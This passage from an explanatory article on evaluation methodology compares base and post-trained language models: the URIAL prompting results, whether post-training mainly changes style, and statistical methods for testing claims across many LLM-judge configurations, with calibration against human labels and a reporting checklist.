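| MT-Bench, both turns | overall score out of 10 | 5.34 | 6.31 |
| Natural Questions, factual questions | correct answer appears in the first sentence | 34.3% | 29.4% |
| IF-Eval, instructions such as length limits | checked by a program | 31.1% | 45.5% |

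The base model still leads on the just-eval-instruct sample with a different judge, GPT-4o. It doesn't lead on the first turn of MT-Bench, although it led by 0.24 points there for Zhao and colleagues. Both first-turn scores are also lower than theirs, by 1.27 points for the base model and 0.72 for the chat model, so differences between two runs of MT-Bench can easily be larger than that lead.

The last two tests, which need no judge model, also have different winners. The base model did even better on Natural Questions without URIAL, scoring 42.2%. But the scoring rule penalises answers that open with a greeting, so style may account for some of the chat model's loss.

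Huang and colleagues also removed parts of URIAL's prompt. Without the rules, the 70B model's average on just-eval-instruct barely changed (4.79 instead of 4.83), but without the examples it fell to 3.81. The examples are detailed, orderly and friendly, and the judge scores answers for depth, clarity and engagement. A base model that imitates the examples should therefore score well on this rubric, whether or not the prompt helps with harder tasks.

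In more recent base-chat pairs, the chat version mostly scores higher, even with Lin and colleagues' questions and aspects. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, repeated the comparison with two Llama 3 pairs and two pairs from EuroLLM, a family of models for European languages, using GPT-4 as the judge. Their average leaves out safety, so the last column adds it back with the same weight as the other aspects. Each figure is the chat version's score minus the base version's, on the five-point scale.

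| Pair | Depth | Engagement | Safety | Average of five | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.35 | +0.66 | +0.14 | +0.77 | +0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +1.86 | +1.47 | +1.02 | +1.50 | +1.42 |
| EuroLLM 9B | +0.12 | −0.30 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | +0.41 | +0.10 | −1.60 | +0.32 | −0.01 |

The Llama chat models lead on every aspect, so no weighting of the aspects could put their base models ahead. The EuroLLM 9B chat model leads on four of the five aspects but trails on engagement, and counting engagement twice would put the base model ahead by 0.03 points. The EuroLLM 1.7B chat model scored only 1.63 on safety, and including that score reduces its lead of 0.32 to a draw.

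Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest that the Llama models have the larger gaps because their post-training included preference optimisation, while EuroLLM's did not. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two families also differ in pretraining. Even so, a result for one pair may not hold for another, since developers don't all use the same stages of post-training.

### Whether post-training mainly changes style

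The dispute matters because Lin and colleagues used URIAL to support a broader claim, that post-training mainly teaches a base model to write like an assistant. This is a version of the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gains its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Their first argument was that the base model usually ranked the chat model's token first when they compared the two models token by token. Their second was that if URIAL's three examples in a prompt can produce nearly the same answers as post-training, the base model must already have had the abilities those answers need.

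For Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1 on single requests, the argument is fairly strong. Two of Zhao and colleagues' results also fit it, and show that the way the example answers are written matters a great deal. When the researchers removed the questions from URIAL's examples and kept only the answers, Llama 3.1 8B still scored 6.83 on the first turn, compared with 6.95 with the full prompt and 6.25 without it. When they replaced the answers with ones from unrelated subjects, the score fell to 3.73.

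But the evidence doesn't establish that post-training changes only style. Scores on a rubric that rewards clarity, depth and engagement will rise when style improves, whether or not anything else does. Lin and colleagues themselves say that training may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that carry out tasks. The IF-Eval result is also a problem for the claim that only style changes, because a friendly tone doesn't help an answer meet a length limit, and Llama 2 70B scored about the same with URIAL as without it (31.1% against 30.9%).

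Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and training with examples from the same dataset. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods gave almost the same first-turn scores with up to 50 examples. On follow-up questions, adding examples to the prompt made the answers worse, while training on more of them made the answers better, although none of the examples had a second turn. The researchers also measured how much each method changed the model's next-token probabilities. URIAL's effect almost vanished after the first few tokens of an answer, while the effect of fine-tuning lasted throughout. That comparison used only 25 examples, but it suggests that training changes more than how the model begins its answers.

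Those who doubt the style claim also can't conclude that post-training added new abilities just because a chat model does better than its base model. A base model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, as Llama 3.1 8B did on follow-up questions. The gap that remains with the best known prompt is the most that post-training could have added on that test, and better prompts have already narrowed it.

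### A property that needs no judge

Some comparisons measure the property under study directly, without a judge model. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Their dataset has about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one experiment, participants pressed one key for real words and another for invented ones. The researchers gave a model the instructions and the earlier trials, and recorded the probability p that it assigned to the key the person pressed next. The model's error on that response is −ln p, so a lower error means a better prediction.

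Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models. For Qwen's instruction-following models, the difference grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models were also improving.

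Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training pushes models towards correct answers, while base models have learned to imitate people's mistakes. The way models write long answers can't explain this difference between base and post-trained models, because each answer is a single key press, which can't contain greetings, lists or disclaimers.

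## Testing a claim across many judge configurations

Binz and colleagues didn't need a judge because a key press is easy to score. Most claims about chat assistants concern open-ended answers, so researchers need a judge and have to find out how much a claim depends on it. The most direct way is to collect each model's answers once and judge those same answers under many configurations.

### Running every reasonable analysis

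Psychologists developed this approach to deal with arbitrary choices in data analysis. Steegen et al. (2016), who call it a multiverse analysis, applied it to two published studies of fertility and religiosity in women. The original analyses involved debatable choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle to treat as fertile and whether to count women who were dating as single. Steegen et al. listed reasonable alternatives for each choice and ran every consistent combination, 120 for the first study and 210 for the second. The first study had reported that fertility affected single and committed women differently (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a significant result. In the second study, 88 of the 210 combinations did.

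In a base-chat study, the judge model, prompt, scale, answer order and tie rule take the place of these choices. The researchers list the configurations they consider defensible before they see any verdicts, run all of them on the stored answers, and publish the chat advantage from each. Committing to a single configuration in advance would stop them from picking a judge that gives the result they want, but readers would still see only one of the possible results, as Steegen et al. point out about preregistered analyses.

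Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, display the results by sorting the estimates from lowest to highest and plotting them as a curve, with marks under each point that show which choices produced it. If all the negative estimates come from one judge, the marks show this. When there are too many combinations to run, they suggest running a random subset, which would suit a search as large as the 4,480 configurations in Salinas and colleagues' study. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) splits a multiverse of 960 combinations into separate plots by measurement method and statistical test.

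Vaugrante and Hagendorff collected sentiment and toxicity ratings that form a judge multiverse of this kind, with 120 configurations for each property. The rated items were single sentences, so the results don't show how much a chat model's advantage over a base model would vary across configurations.

### Which configurations to include

Simonsohn and colleagues include an analysis only if it fits the theory under test, is statistically valid and isn't redundant with another. All three conditions also apply to judges.

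Every judge configuration has to measure the property in the claim. If the claim is that post-training makes answers more accurate, a prompt that rewards friendliness doesn't belong in the set. A researcher interested in both properties needs two analyses, because averaging the results would measure neither property.

The second means that the configuration has to work. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) applies fixed operational, null and utility gates to each judge configuration. Its test calls include pairs of identical answers, which reveal whether a judge finds differences that don't exist, and pairs with a known better answer, shown in both orders. For a base-chat study, some test pairs should contain base-model answers. A known flaw can also rule out part of a configuration. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges using a scale from −3 to 3 overrated toxicity by an average of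 0.31 points (after conversion to a range of 1 to 7), probably because they read 0 as "neutral". This is a good reason to leave out that scale, or to use it only with a prompt that defines each score.

Redundant configurations affect the overall result because every configuration counts equally. Five paraphrases of one prompt give that prompt five times the weight of a prompt with only one version, and three versions of Qwen give the Qwen family three times the weight of a family with only one model.

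Configurations that pass all three tests can still differ in quality. Steegen et al. recommend including all plausible options, not only the most plausible, but they add that variation is uninformative when one option is clearly the best. Thakur and colleagues' study of eleven judges shows how much one bad judge can change an average. For the Llama 2 13B pair, the judges' average chat advantage is −13.9 points, but it is −10.7 without Gemma 2B, the worst judge, which accepted more than half of all wrong answers. Including Gemma 2B brings the average closer to the human figure of −16.25, but only because its large error happens to offset the smaller errors of most of the others. The median, −11.5, depends much less on a single bad judge.

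### Six results from two judges

Suppose two judges each use three prompts to compare a base model with its chat model. The table gives the chat model's advantage in points.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 12 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Judge B | 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The overall mean is 5.5 points, and the chat model leads in five of the six cells. To see where the variation comes from, take the squared distance of each judge's mean and each prompt's mean from 5.5, multiplied by the number of cells behind that mean:

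judge: 3 · [(10 − 5.5)² + (1 − 5.5)²] = 121.5

prompt: 2 · [(8 − 5.5)² + (3 − 5.5)² + (5.5 − 5.5)²] = 25.

The squared distances of all six cells from 5.5 add up to 147.5, which leaves 1 for the interaction between judge and prompt. The judge accounts for 82% of the variation, the prompt for 17% and the interaction for less than 1%. The interaction is small because both judges respond to the prompts in nearly the same way. Judges do not always respond so similarly, as the title of the multilingual study *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) indicates.

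The 82% is specific to these two judges and three prompts, and it would be much lower if the second judge were similar to judge A. The researcher can still use it to decide what to investigate next, namely why the judges differ by 9 points. The best estimate is close to 10 if human labels support judge A and close to 1 if they support judge B. With weight w on judge A, the combined estimate is 1 + 9w, so anyone who sets the weight after seeing the table can report any figure from 1 to 10.

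The six combinations of judge and prompt are not independent tests, because they use the same answers and each judge appears in three of them. Five positive results out of six are therefore weaker evidence than they would be from independent tests. If six independent tests were each equally likely to come out positive or negative, at least five would be positive 11% of the time. If the prompts made no difference, there would in effect be only two tests, one per judge, and both would be positive 25% of the time.

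Treating the cells as independent also makes the estimate look too precise. A standard 95% interval from six separate results would run from −0.2 to 11.2 points. If the aim is to generalise to other judges, the sample consists of two judge means, 10 and 1, and the interval runs from about −52 to 63. Results from two judges that disagree this much are almost no help in predicting a third judge's result, however many prompts each judge uses.

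Simonsohn and colleagues show that a count of signs can be misleading. In a study of whether hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, 1,704 of 1,728 analyses had the predicted sign. Simonsohn and colleagues then shuffled the names among the hurricanes many times, which removed any real link, and reran all the analyses after each shuffle. About 16% of the shuffles gave results at least as one-sided as the original (p = 0.156).

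In a study of job applications, all 90 analyses found that applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls from employers, but the test on signs gave p = 0.125. The researchers count a shuffled dataset that exactly matches the observed result as half, so all 90 signs agreed in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets. The test on the median effect size gave much stronger evidence, with p below 0.002.

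A base-chat study can use the same test. For each question, a coin toss decides whether to swap the labels "base" and "chat", and the same decision applies to every configuration. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how large the average chat advantage would be if the labels made no difference.

### Resampling whole questions

The same principle applies to confidence intervals. A bootstrap estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the existing data. To keep related verdicts together, the researcher draws questions, not verdicts:

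1. Draw n questions at random from the n in the study, allowing repeats.
2. For each question drawn, take every verdict on it, from all judges, prompts, answer orders, conversation turns and reruns.
3. Recalculate the chat advantage in each configuration, along with the average and the differences between configurations.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of each result.

Drawing verdicts separately would treat six opinions on one answer as six answers. If m verdicts on the same question have a correlation of ρ with each other and each has variance σ², the variance of the mean over n questions is

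σ² · [1 + (m − 1) · ρ] / (m · n).

With six verdicts per question and a correlation of 0.6, the true standard error is twice what it would be for independent verdicts.

Yorke used this method with 20,000 draws. For the verdict-only prompt, the interval around the 4.09-point drop in GPT-4.1 mini's score runs from 2.47 to 5.68, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the drop. For the accuracy-first criteria, the interval around the change of −0.49 runs from −1.90 to +0.95, which includes zero. Keeping the questions together also let Yorke find that only 131 of the 496 had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

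These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of judge. In the invented example, using 100,000 questions would make the estimates of 10 and 1 very precise without bringing them closer together.

### Separating prompt effects from random reruns

A judge that gives different verdicts under two prompts may be responding to the wording, or its verdicts may vary even when the prompt stays the same. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with two judges that each choose answer A half the time. One chooses A or B with equal probability under every prompt, while the other always chooses A under half the prompts and always B under the rest.

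To tell these apart, they run every prompt several times in both answer orders. They start from the probability that two verdicts on the same question disagree when each uses a randomly chosen prompt and order, and divide it into four parts:

total disagreement = prompt + order + interaction of prompt and order + rerun.

With few reruns, the usual estimate of the prompt part is too high. If a coin-tossing judge answers twice under each of two prompts, the prompts will show different shares of A 62.5% of the time, although the wording has no effect. With K prompts and R runs of each prompt in each order, the average excess is

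(K − 1) / (2 · K · R) · rerun part.

The excess arises because the usual estimate compares each verdict with itself as well as with the others, and a verdict always agrees with itself. Feng and colleagues remove this excess by counting agreement only between different runs. In one check, they gave Qwen identical prompts under different labels, so the true prompt effect was zero. With two runs each, the usual estimate was 0.041 and the corrected estimate was −0.005.

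The correction can change which judge looks more sensitive to wording. On 50 items, Qwen3.6's estimated sensitivity was higher than Gemma 3's before correction (0.025 against 0.019) but lower after it (0.005 against 0.018). The evidence for this reversal is strong for those 50 items but borderline for other items of the same kind.

Lowering the temperature also has a surprising effect. The table shows the components for Qwen on 40 items with 48 prompts.

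| Component | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Prompt, uncorrected | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Prompt, corrected | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Order | 0.055 | 0.178 |

At temperature 0, Qwen nearly always repeats its verdict, but the verdict depends more on the prompt and the answer order than it does at higher temperatures. Suppose a judge sampled at a higher temperature chooses the chat answer 60% of the time with one wording and the base answer 60% of the time with another. At temperature 0, each slight preference becomes a fixed verdict. Repeatability is therefore no evidence that another prompt would give the same result, and testing several prompts is more important at temperature 0.

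The effect of temperature also depended on how ties were counted. Feng and colleagues took four votes per question, two in each order. At temperature 0, the share of two-two ties rose from 19% to 39%. Lowering the temperature reduced accuracy by 1.9 points when a tie counted as no decision, but raised it by 8.0 points when a coin toss settled ties. The difference between these two changes is clearly different from zero, although neither change is on its own.

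The experiments cover over a million judgments by six judge models, but none of those judgments compare a base model with a chat model. The experiments measure changes in individual verdicts. Yorke's method, which subtracts test-retest disagreement, does the same for two prompts. A change of prompt can therefore have a large effect by this measure without changing the chat model's advantage over the base model.

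### Which verdicts need a second look

Some questions are harder to judge than others. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate how likely a panel's majority verdict on each question is to be wrong, without using any correct answers. They first fit a model of how the judges behave. For question i, judge j and condition c (such as swapped answers or a stricter rubric), it describes the probability p that the judge chooses answer A as

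log(p / (1 − p)) = aⱼ · qᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κⱼ_c + random error.

qᵢ is the panel's shared preference on the question, aⱼ is how strongly the judge follows that preference, and bⱼ is the judge's general tendency to choose A. The last two terms are the condition's effect on the whole panel and its additional effect on that judge.

Three warning signs then make up the risk score: a shared preference close to 50–50, a judge whose confidence doesn't match the prediction from the other judges, and verdicts that change with the conditions. Ba and colleagues convert each sign into a percentile z between 0 and 1 and combine them as

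risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁) · (1 − z₂) · (1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

One very high percentile is enough to raise the risk sharply. On one Chatbot Arena question, all the judges agreed on an answer that the human voter had rejected. The risk score was still 0.967, because the verdict was extremely sensitive to the conditions.

The table shows the majority verdict's error rate on all questions and on the half with the lowest risk. The last column uses a simpler measure, the uncertainty of the panel's average probability.

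| Benchmark | All questions | Lowest-risk half | Lowest-risk half, simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.9% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 29.0% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 19.0% |

The simpler measure provides much of the improvement. On Chatbot Arena, almost one in five verdicts differ from the human vote even in the safer half, though some of these differences are probably a matter of taste.

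A researcher comparing base and chat models should use such scores to choose which verdicts humans check rather than to drop questions. If rambling base-model answers are the hardest to judge, dropping the risky questions would remove many of the base model's failures and make post-training look less useful than it is.

### Calibration with human labels

Calibration uses a sample of human labels to estimate a judge's errors and correct its scores. Studies still rarely compare a judge with humans at all. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a language-model judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

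For verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect", a researcher can estimate sensitivity and specificity from the labelled answers and solve for the true share of correct answers:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Each model needs its own labels, because a judge may make different errors on base and chat answers. In the earlier example of unequal errors, the judge puts the chat model 11 points ahead although both models are equally accurate. The table shows the result of correcting the scores with different labels.

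| Labels used | Chat model | Base model | Chat advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 47.0% | +11.0 |
| Both models, pooled | 67.3% | 52.7% | +14.7 |
| Chat answers only | 60.0% | 46.3% | +13.8 |
| Each model separately | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |

Correcting the judge's scores with pooled labels makes the false advantage larger. The correction widens gaps to offset the judge's average tendency to shrink them, but this gap comes entirely from the difference between the judge's errors on base and chat models. Even a large, careful validation study has the same problem if it covers only chat models.

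With ratings, the correction is the average difference between human and judge on the labelled answers:

corrected mean = judge's mean on all answers + mean of (human − judge) on labelled answers.

The researcher calculates this for each model and subtracts one result from the other. The labelled questions should be a random sample, and the raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer.

This correction leaves considerable uncertainty when the sample of human labels is small. If the judge and the human raters disagree on 15% of correct-or-incorrect verdicts, the correction adds a standard error to the chat advantage of up to about 4 points with 200 labels per model, or 1.7 points with 1,000. A few hundred labels are therefore enough to confirm an advantage of 20 points, but not one of 3 points.

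One set of labels can calibrate every configuration in the multiverse. After correction, all the configurations estimate the same human-labelled gap, so they should differ only by sampling error. Calibration also provides a principled way to give poor judges less weight. The first formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was about 0.87 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.38 for Gemma 2B on the quiz questions. Dividing by the smaller number magnifies random error more. If the uncorrected scores were equally precise, weighting each judge by the precision of its corrected score would give GPT-4 Turbo about five times Gemma's weight.

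### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges reduces their independent errors but leaves the errors they share. If each judge's estimate of the chat advantage has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the error of an average over m judges has a standard deviation of

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / m).

With σ at 4 points and no correlation, five judges reduce the error to 1.8 points. With a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it only to 3.1, and adding more judges can't bring it below 2.8. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share. If every judge overrates polished writing by enough to add 3 points to the chat advantage, the panel's average will be 3 points too high.

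Ba and colleagues warn that judges may agree for the same wrong reason, since they may share training data, writing norms and safety policies. With 17 judges on each panel, the majority was still wrong on 34% of Chatbot Arena questions and 23% of MMLU questions. It is sensible to choose judges from different developers, but only comparison with human labels or known answers can reveal an error that they all make.

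A panel can also give more weight to the judges expected to do best on each text. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor for each of ten judges. The predictor uses features such as text length and topic to estimate whether the judge's score will be close to a human expert's. For each text, their system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights their scores by that reliability. The resulting scores correlated better with human ratings than those of any single judge or fixed panel they tested. Accuracy peaked at about five to eight judges and fell slightly with more.

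If this system were used to compare base and chat models, it could choose different judges for their answers to the same question, and the difference in scores would then partly reflect the difference in judges. Researchers could avoid this by using the same judges and weights for both answers. They would also need to add base-model answers to the training data, because the predictors were trained on summaries and document-based answers.

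For any panel of judges, the average should appear alongside the individual results. In the invented example, the average for judges A and B is 5.5 points, which hides that one judge's scores show a large improvement and the other's show almost none.

### What a base-chat study should report

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a general checklist for papers that use language models as judges. For a comparison of base and chat models, the report should contain:

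- the exact base and chat checkpoints, the prompt format and generation settings for each, and the stored answers
- the claim, including whether it concerns the direction or the size of the chat advantage, and the smallest advantage that would matter
- the list of judge configurations, fixed before judging, with a reason for each one included and each obvious alternative left out
- the version of every judge, the full prompts, the scale, the cut-off, the answer orders, the tie rule and the number of unreadable verdicts for each model
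- the chat advantage under every configuration, with intervals from resampling whole questions
- the variation due to judge, prompt and answer order, and the result of rerunning each configuration unchanged
- the number of human labels for each model, the judge's error rates on base and chat answers separately, and the chat advantage before and after calibration
- every verdict, with its question, model, judge, prompt, order and run, so that others can apply a different weighting or leave out a judge
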